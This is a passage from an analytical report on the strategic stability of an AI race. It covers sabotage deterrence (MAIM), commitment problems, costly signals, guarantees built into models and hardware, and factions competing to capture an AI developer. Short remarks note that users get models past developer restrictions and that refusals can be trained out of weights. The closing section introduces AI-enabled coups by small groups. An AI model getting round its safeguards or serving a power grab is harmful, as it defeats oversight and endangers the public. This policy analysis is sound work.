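| 0.75 | Cost below 4 | Cost below 0.9 |
| 0.95 | Cost below 4 | Cost below 1.9 |

A rise of ten percentage points is enough to provoke an expensive war if the leader bargains hard, but with a generous leader it would do so only if fighting cost almost nothing.

The speed of the leader's rise affects a rival's decision to go to war as much as its size does. If the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.05, the rival never prefers war, regardless of how destructive war would be, because at each step the leader can compensate the rival for its loss with a share of the current stake. The same rise in a single step leads to war.

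These results assume that both sides know all the numbers, that war is decisive, that the leader's rise is certain and that fighting now prevents it for good. The last assumption fits sabotage poorly, because a leader can rebuild a damaged AI project and the saboteur may have to strike repeatedly. But the saboteur may also lose far less than it would in a war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to see a rival's superintelligence project as a mortal threat whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to disable such projects before they are finished, which leaves a government that foresees this with little reason to start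 one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. It considers a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. That speedup would turn the nine small steps in the example above into something closer to one large step.

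A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI project would begin with spying. It could then escalate to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on facilities and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also think the leader can't do much to protect itself, since a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

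The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD deters a nuclear attack with the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It points out that such a threat doesn't require forces that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, since the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent in any case.

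However, a missile launch is easy to identify, whereas a saboteur has to judge how dangerous an unfinished project will become. Sabotage also threatens a much smaller loss than nuclear retaliation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If sabotage works nine times out of ten and destroys only what the state has invested, trying is still worthwhile when the prize, supposedly world dominance, is worth more than ten times the investment.

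Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend heavily on protection, push it towards less dangerous research methods, and reveal its intentions if it continued anyway. They also doubt that any state would continue once it expected its rivals to escalate. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the deterrent a threat of wider conflict, which is as hard to make credible as any other threat of war.

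MAIM is also less mutual when one side controls most of the AI capability. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), observes that a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI to disable the leader's stronger one. A threat to sabotage its AI in return would hardly deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading systems. On this reasoning, concentration makes sabotage most attractive to the states with the least AI of their own to lose.

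To maintain mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders known, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves ordinary customers. They also favour agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. But they want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, and many of the measures that keep out terrorists also hinder foreign spy services. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who wants MAIM to work therefore has a reason to oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

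### From fear to a standoff in three steps

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises and states how confident he is in each. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability of this at 70%. A small lead could grow quickly once AI systems automate AI research, and Chinese intelligence would probably follow American progress closely. The premise could fail if progress were too fast for China to notice in time, or too slow for the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would leave China time to react. However, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models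 will lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons might protect China even from a superintelligent opponent.

The second premise is that China, expecting this, will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability at 60%. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. This is the commitment problem again. But China would have to fear retaliation, especially for physical attacks on American soil. Cyberattacks between states are already common, but missile strikes on another country's civilian computing facilities would break with established practice.

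China might also have a better option than sabotage. Mueller suggests that it could let American developers do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. A rival with good spies and enough computing power benefits in part from the leader's progress, and sabotage would destroy the work it hoped to steal. Delaney doubts that China has enough computing power, and thinks it might be unable to keep up even if it had the same models.

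The third premise, also at 60%, is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington might see any concession as surrender. The government might also think China is bluffing, or expect to continue its work in protected or scattered facilities.

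Multiplying the three credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. They also imply two figures that Delaney doesn't give. The chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. This is the path that could lead to war, and it is two-thirds as likely as the path to restraint. And since the second premise already includes a six-month delay, the chance of such a delay is at least 42%, higher than the 25% Delaney assigns to it.

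Delaney's definitions also leave out the best outcome for MAIM. If the United States expected sabotage and therefore never raced, China would have nothing to attack, and the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked perfectly. Delaney recognises this possibility, remarking that the best American strategy may be not to race visibly, but he leaves it out of the multiplication. His credences are one informed person's judgement, and are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

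### Knowing when to act

Sabotage can prevent an advantage only if the rival recognises the danger in time. Critics of MAIM say it lacks a red line, a clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. Delaney notes that the leader could add computing power and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Even the automation of AI research is a matter of degree, and nobody can say what percentage would justify an attack. Anthropic, for instance, estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work, under human supervision.

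Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough case. They add that deterrence often works without exact thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Where talks fail, a rival could use a small act of sabotage to warn the leader that it had gone too far. This may work if the leader can tell a warning from the start of a war, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja want the escalation ladder to be common knowledge.

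Poor intelligence is harder to overcome. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was building superintelligence. Or it might track the chips but miss a new model design that made them far more productive. In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised.

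A made-up example shows how often alarms could be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. An intelligence service detects this 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival is not close. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a project that was not close to superintelligence. If it waited for confirmation, it might act too late.

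Better spying would reduce both errors but has drawbacks. According to AI Frontiers, the secrets that reveal how far a project has come may also help the spy's country catch up, so the leader can't tell whether a rival is spying to monitor its progress or to overtake it. The leader also has a reason to spread false information about its progress. If each side believes the other is about to attack, each may decide to attack first.

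Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that critics wrongly blame them on MAIM. States would spy on each other and misread what they found even if nobody had proposed the doctrine. This reply works for the doctrine's description of the world but less well for its advice, because states that prepare for sabotage and agree to leave their data centres exposed will find it easier to act on a false alarm. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend would make that harder, so the risk depends heavily on whether inspections or attack plans come first. Attack plans seem more likely to come first because, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, cyber commands need little prompting to develop them.

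They also dispute how much warning rivals would have. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to set their red line much earlier, when the leader's work looks more like ordinary commercial research. Any attack would then be harder to justify and more likely to be a mistake.

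Some critics would rather reduce the need for sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry and defences robust enough to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead. In the worked example, p would then rise less. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to strike beforehand.

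### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The case for preventive action assumes that the leader's future advantage would be decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons. James Fearon's 1995 article explained why the prospect of such an advantage could lead to war, but he doubts that AI will create that prospect. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by making possible a first strike that destroyed an opponent's entire arsenal, or by providing a nearly perfect defence against whatever the opponent launched.

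A disarming strike would work only if thousands of uncertain steps all went right. The attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at about the same time, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The system that drew up the plan, however intelligent, could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, random movements and control systems cut off from outside networks. The attacker would still lose cities if some warheads survived.

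Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack seems even harder to achieve. A rival could respond by adding missiles and decoys, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or choosing other means of delivery. He grants that AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders or officers would defeat these countermeasures, but says nuclear deterrence might then not be among the five biggest problems.

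North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear crises are more like auctions, in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

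This undermines the worked example. If neither side can fight a decisive war, a rise in the leader's odds from 0.5 to 0.95 doesn't let it dictate terms on anything the rival considers vital. A nuclear-armed state would then have little reason to start a war over an AI lead. But Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-protected nuclear forces. He expects AI to help attackers or defenders in conventional wars against other states, or over territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a controller could still gain a great deal of power over them.

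Hendrycks and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that AI could upset the nuclear balance. They imagine AI that could track submarines, locate mobile launchers or design a working missile shield. They also distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn that balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which one state could subdue its adversaries by other means while their nuclear weapons still worked. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure might give a state this kind of dominance. Fearon argues, however, that a nuclear state can respond to any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. That is plausible for an invasion but less clear for a slow loss of economic and technological influence, because there may be no single moment that seems worth a nuclear crisis.

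Rendall and colleagues object to the confidence of such forecasts. They suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond current understanding, but a threat that is hard to picture is not necessarily unlikely. This objection is fair, though it gives no estimate of the danger. Fearon has described particular obstacles, while those who think AI will overcome them have mostly listed weapons without showing that these would work together, untested, on the first attempt. Given what is known about nuclear forces, his case is stronger, but it weakens as the imagined AI moves further beyond anything that exists.

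How much a leader could gain also depends on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, say that if it does, one state could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce others. If it doesn't, the leader would gain much less, mostly wealth, influence and an edge in smaller wars.

### Fear without a decisive advantage

A rival could have a reason to attack even if it thinks the leader is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. In the example, suppose that war would cost the rival 2, and that the leader's odds of winning will either jump to 0.95 next period or stay at 0.5 for good. War today is worth 3 to the rival. If r is the chance of a jump, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × 3, or 3.7 − 2.7r, so the rival prefers war once r is above about 26%. A much costlier war, such as a nuclear one, would remove the reason to attack.

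Mueller agrees with Patell and Guest that a mistaken belief about AI could be enough to provoke an attack. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think superpowers might do so again if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so two of them could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

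Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks a faster race might be safer. In her view, the dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's capabilities and intentions, and quick, open progress would shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger. He warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. The commitment problem partly supports Brundage, because clear information about a large and sudden shift in power could make war more likely.

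*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examined whether the development of AGI could lead to preventive war. It used a framework of variables that shape this risk, worked through three scenarios, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarised the findings by saying that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also warned that government advisers who tell leaders how much AI may change the world could strengthen the beliefs that tempt those leaders to attack.

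Burdette and Demelash also found that states are relatively more likely to attack preventively to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which presents the same framework and three scenarios, reports the same result. The state most likely to strike first may therefore be the one that already controls AGI.

The worked example suggests that a leader that expects to lose its advantage can have a stronger incentive to attack than its rival does. Suppose the leader has a 0.95 chance of winning and expects it to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. War today is worth 9.5 minus its cost, while peace is worth 1 now plus 0.9 times whatever the leader could get by fighting at even odds later. Under the same assumptions as before, the leader prefers war at any cost below 8.5, compared with a limit of 4 for the rival,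 which started from even odds. A controller also knows what its own system can do, whereas a rival that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

If the other state has nuclear weapons, the losses may far exceed either limit. This is consistent with the low absolute probability that Burdette and Demelash report. Sabotage, theft and attacks on weaker states lead to far smaller losses. A controller that expects its monopoly to be brief has a reason to use these methods to extend it, and rivals who foresee this have another reason to act before the controller's system is ready.

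## Whether a leader can reassure its rivals

A leader could try to avoid a preventive attack by showing restraint, so that its rivals no longer fear it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States consider this out of self-interest, because a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if America won. The obstacle is the commitment problem, which is that a leader cannot credibly promise to remain restrained once it is more powerful.

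### Why a promise loses its force

Patell and Guest divide the obstacle into two problems. The first, the *power-shift problem*, is that any penalty for breaking the promise looks small beside the gains from dominance. Forfeiting a trillion dollars would hurt any government today, but might seem trivial to one whose economy AI had multiplied. Damage to the leader's reputation may also be too weak a penalty. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer prosperity among partners to ruling a hostile world, but they doubt that this would be enough.

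The *type-shift problem* is that a leader's intentions can change. Game theorists use "type" for what others can't observe about a player, which here means how much the leader would want to dominate. Their models usually hold type fixed, but a new government may be more aggressive than the one that promised restraint, and the same officials may want more power once they can get it. A record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would behave with this kind of power, because nobody has ever held it.

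### What a costly signal can prove

Any leader can promise restraint, so a leader might try to reassure its rivals with a costly signal. This is an action that either gives rivals information because it requires a sacrifice or changes what the leader will later want to do. The appendix to Patell and Guest's paper tests four kinds of costly signal in a simple game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

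Suppose that peace without domination is worth 0 to both sides and that each side loses 2 in a war. If the leader dominates the rival, the rival loses 10, an aggressive leader gains 8, and a restrained leader gains nothing. These numbers are illustrative; the paper uses letters.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it separate a restrained leader from one biding its time? | Can it hold back an aggressive leader? |
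| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Only in a special case | Yes, if the penalty is at least 8 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Only in the same special case | Yes, if the deposit is at least 8 |

Mobilising troops is partly a sunk cost, and it can show that a state is serious about fighting. Sunk costs are much worse at showing that a state is peaceful. In the example, a restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid a war in which it would lose 2. An aggressive leader would accept up to 10, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 8. The rival learns nothing, since the aggressive leader will match any sunk cost that the restrained one would accept. Installment costs,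 such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fail for the same reason.

A leader ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized for breaking its word, for instance by making a solemn public vow. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 8 from breaking the vow, before any penalty. If the penalty is 5, it makes the vow, waits, then breaks it and is still 3 ahead. If the penalty is 8 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the vow. An aggressive leader will still make the same vow as a restrained one, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces, but it is safe with either.

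The textbook example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if war comes, so building one shows a willingness to fight. To reassure rivals, a leader must instead put down a deposit that it gets back by staying peaceful. This works even if voters and foreign governments are unwilling to punish a broken promise.

The special case in the table is an aggressive leader that would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. Suppose it loses 3 by leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 12. It then gets −3 if it makes the promise and keeps it, −4 if it makes the promise and breaks it, and −2 if it refuses to promise, which leads to war. The aggressive leader therefore refuses, which reveals that it is aggressive, and the rival attacks. When both kinds of leader accept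 a sufficient penalty, the rival learns less about which kind it faces, but nobody has to fight.

Patell and Guest also use the game to show how a signal can fail if the leader's intentions might change. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination, which is 2/10, or 20%. They apply this threshold to the tied-hands promise in their appendix, but it doesn't quite fit there, because a penalty of 8 would also stop a leader that turned aggressive later. The threshold matters if the penalty is smaller than 8, or if a future leader might value dominance at more than 8. To satisfy the rival, the penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious government that might come to power. The necessary size is hard to estimate, and it is even harder to get a legislature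 to accept such a penalty.

### Taking the option away

A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to dominate later. For example, the leader could show that its AI systems lack dangerous abilities, or would refuse to use them even when ordered to.

Developers already write model specifications, which set out how their AI systems should behave, and train models to follow them. The easiest way for the United States to offer some reassurance would be to have a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty added to these documents, in line with its pledges under the UN Charter. This would be a modest signal of good intentions even if officials could easily get round it, but it would be far from a guarantee. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals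 away. Rivals would need proof that the model they had inspected was the one in use, and that nobody was training another in a secret data centre.

Hardware limits might be harder to evade. Engineers have proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, mechanisms on the hardware that would restrict what AI systems running on it could do. The technology may take several years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. It also wouldn't stop an AI system without military skills from contributing to general research that produced a weapon.

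A guarantee must also cover future AI systems, since current ones help to build them. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits. Such refusal conflicts with the common safety aim of letting people correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A method for making an AI system permanently respect other states' sovereignty could also be used to make it permanently follow a dictator's orders.

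*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To reassure rivals, they would have to make up much of the leader's arsenal and detect attacks reliably. The owner would have a reason to fake an attack and the enemy would have a reason to hide one, so each side would press for rules that it secretly knew how to cheat. A missile that disabled itself over a particular country would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. The closest existing devices are the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but these constrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

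Escrow, in which an independent party holds the leader's assets, is a reducible cost and leaves domination possible. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the leader would have an incentive to wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest solving this with computer chips, which the United States could house in a country it doesn't control and keep using remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive leader that wanted to steal them back would have to strike the host and its victim at about the same time. But in the example, the chips would have to be worth at least 8 to the leader after AI had made it richer, when it might have plenty of other chips.

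A more drastic version would cut power to the leader's military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm from the sensors could disarm a state that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today. They also note that rivals may demand further concessions from a state that has found a way to bind itself.

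Ordinary law offers weaker measures that need no new technology. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, and could end the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Regular diplomacy would also help, because a leader's intentions can change and each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence of them.

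In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests building on this agreement. The agreement restricts what a government may hand over to AI, but not what the government itself may do with an AI advantage.

### When the rival is unsure

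So far we have assumed that the rival is certain the leader will be able to dominate it. A real government would probably doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the leader will obtain it, and whether the leader would use it. The leader would then have to prove much less to reassure its rival.

Suppose the rival in the example sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the leader would then achieve it, and a 60% chance that the leader would use it. The chance of being dominated is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. This is below the 20% at which an attack becomes worthwhile, so the rival waits. If the rival were certain that dominance was possible and that the leader would achieve it, the leader would have to bring the 60% down to 20% to prevent an attack. A more destructive war raises the threshold. If the rival would lose 8 in a war, as it might in a nuclear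 war, it would attack only if the chance of being dominated was above 80%.

A rival that expects to catch up needs even less reassurance, because the leader's promise has to last only until the rival has caught up. An escrow arrangement that ends after some years could therefore last long enough.

But reassurance can draw attention to the threat. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons are coming. Suppose the rules lower a rival's estimate that the leader would use its dominance from 60% to 40%, but raise its estimate that dominance is possible from 50% to 80%. The overall chance that the leader could dominate and would do so rises from 30% to 32%, even though the leader now seems more peaceful. Measures that a government could adopt for ordinary reasons, such as stronger legislative control over war, avoid most of this problem.

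In a series of exercises about a crisis over AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. That is consistent with the claim that doubt about dominance has a calming effect, though the participants didn't have to face the consequences of a war.

### Keeping capabilities level

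A leader that shows restraint still has its advantage, so rivals have to trust it. A leader could instead prevent the advantage from arising by slowing down, sharing technology or giving rivals defensive tools, such as fixes for flaws its AI finds in their software. If the odds in a future conflict stay roughly even, a rival won't face a worse bargain later, so it has no reason to fight now.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, that each invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and that both make their societies harder to disrupt. He expects this to work because he thinks AI will improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. No single moment would then threaten either side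 with defeat.

If AI systems that do AI research turned a small lead into a large one within months, rivals would need luck to stay level, and Mazarr concedes that a sharp threshold could change both governments' calculations. A balance between rivals could also encourage recklessness, even if it made sabotage less attractive. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams have the strongest reason to neglect safety when they are closely matched and know each other's capabilities.

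### Not building the system

If nobody builds the system, rivals have no future dominance to fear. But a state that stops alone may let another take the lead. Jim Mitre, interviewed in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), warns that a moratorium could let China get ahead, and that a crash programme to win might provoke China to race. A pause therefore reassures a rival only if each side can verify that the other has stopped.

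*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a RAND paper by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states developing AGI. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, until AGI arrives, both repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Without supervision at home, neither can make a credible commitment even if both want restraint, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. The state with more to lose from openness limits what the two can achieve, so the other may benefit from helping it with monitoring technology.

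A pause is most fragile when AGI seems near, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but here the reason is that little time is left to punish a state that cheats. Only arrangements that tie a state's position after AGI to its earlier conduct may still deter cheating. Those arrangements would have to hold even after the state they were meant to punish had won, which is the power-shift problem again.

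### Sharing control and sharing the gains

In an international project, rival states would jointly build the system and decide how to use it. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946. A partner with engineers on site and a vote over the system's use doesn't have to rely on the leader's goodwill. If it sabotaged the project, it would also damage its own property.

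Sceptics reply that some country has to host the computers. The host could expel its partners and keep the system, so the project's members would face the commitment problem among themselves. Dividing the chips and the weights between countries, so that no member could run the system alone, would make a seizure less useful, but it wouldn't stop members from using what they had learned in a secret project at home. States outside the project would also face a controller stronger than any one of its members.

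Sharing the benefits is less demanding than sharing control. A cure for a disease may be worth much more to a rival than the leader loses by sharing it. In the worked example, suppose the leader promises benefits that are worth 3 to the rival and that the leader loses 1 by providing. The rival receives them only if the leader doesn't dominate it. Waiting is then worthwhile for the rival as long as the chance of domination is below 5/13, or about 38%, compared with 20% without the promise.

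However, the leader could avoid the loss from sharing by breaking its word, so the penalty needed to keep an aggressive leader to its word rises from 8 to 9. Benefits that the leader delivers early don't add to this temptation, but they leave it with less to withhold if the rival misbehaves.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller put less weight on winning the rival's trust. Their Rideout strategy would develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, without trying to win the race or slow it. They take the name from nuclear strategy, where a force able to ride out an attack didn't have to respond at once. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, they recall that the 1950s fear of surprise attack had eased by the late 1960s, once each superpower was confident that the other couldn't disarm it. They compare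 developing AI to shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew has limited control over the boat and must above all keep it upright.

A rival has less reason to sabotage an industry that would recover quickly. It is less clear how resilience would affect China's own fears. If only America becomes resilient, China faces a leader that it can neither overtake nor stop, which might encourage it to act before the defences are complete. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortified data centres for a related reason. The Cold War comparison supports resilience on both sides, but the superpowers reached it only after years in which one or both felt exposed. A sceptic may also doubt that any defence would hold against a superintelligence, but the same doubt applies to promises.

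Rideout is meant to preserve the government's long-term options, which is the central aim of *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026). Chessen examines seven standard strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions, and warns that committing to one too early or too late closes off the others. Keeping options open is sensible for a government that doesn't know how fast AI will advance. To a rival, however, one of the options the leader preserves is domination, and the strongest forms of reassurance work by removing that option.

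## How the contest to capture an AI developer works

A faction inside the state or firm that controls an AI system can try to capture the system by taking over the offices that have authority over it. Capture changes who controls the system, which treaties and reassurance do not, and it avoids the damage that sabotage causes. Economists model such struggles as contests in which every side spends resources to compete and only the winner gets anything in return.

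### What factions will spend on control

In the standard model, from the economist Gordon Tullock, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the resources that all the factions put into the contest. Resources include anything a faction gives up to try to win, such as legal fees, favours and its leaders' time.

Suppose two equal factions each value control of a developer at 100. If one spends 25, the other does best to spend 25 too, which gives it a 50% chance of winning and an average gain of 25. Spending 30 would raise its chance to about 55% but lower its average gain to 24.5, and spending 20 would lower the gain to 24.4. Together, the factions spend 50, half of what control is worth to each of them.

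*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) gives a general solution. If n equal factions each spend x on a prize worth Z, one more unit of spending raises a faction's chance of winning by (n − 1)x/(nx)². The faction stops when that increase multiplied by Z equals the one unit spent, so x = (n − 1)Z/n². Together the factions spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is two-thirds for three factions and nine-tenths for ten. Each of the ten spends only 9% of the prize's value, so a contest with many factions can be very wasteful even when no single faction seems to spend much. Doubling the value of control doubles what every faction spends.

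That last result assumes that a prize of 200 matters twice as much as a prize of 100. But lobbyists often spend far less than the favours they seek are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues explain it by supposing that each further gain matters less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the prize, for instance, doubling the prize raises spending by only about 41%. An executive who already has more money than he can use may think this way about control of an AI firm, but someone who expects the winner to put him in prison probably won't.

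People in laboratory contests spend more than the model predicts, by an average of 72% across 30 experiments with this kind of contest (Sheremeta 2018, *Experimental Research on Contests*). At that rate, three factions would together spend more than the prize was worth. Some participants spend money when there is no prize, apparently because they like winning. But these experiments use small sums, and Dickson and colleagues' theory predicts the most overspending on small prizes, so the 72% figure may not apply to a contest worth billions.

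An incumbent usually has an advantage. Suppose each unit that the chief executive's side spends counts as much as four of the challenger's, because the chief executive's side controls appointments and information. Each side then spends 16 instead of 25, and the incumbent wins 80% of the time. Sheremeta finds that weaker players also spend less against stronger ones in laboratory experiments. An entrenched controller may therefore face little open opposition. A scandal or a divided board can start a fight by making the sides more equal.

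The factions may also want control to different degrees. If one values it at 200 and the other at 100, the first spends about 44, the second spends about 22, and the first wins two times in three. The contest therefore favours people who badly want power. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard feared this, among other things, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposed plans to license the development of frontier models. He thought licensing would leave the full models with a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. People who craved power but couldn't get the weights would then seek senior posts at those companies, or in the government departments that decided who had access. He also thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, which would give companies a strong incentive to try to capture it.

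### How control becomes power over others

The value of control depends on what its holder could do with it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and are far more capable than those that existed when they wrote. The table lists the three risk factors they identify and adds the responses that each would encourage.

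| Risk factor | Who gains the means | Who is threatened | What the threatened have reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open loyalty: an AI workforce obeys only an institution's leaders | Heads of state, military commanders, chief executives | Legislatures, courts, opponents, boards, and the staff whom AI replaces | Block the deployment, insist on divided command, or act before the staff have gone |
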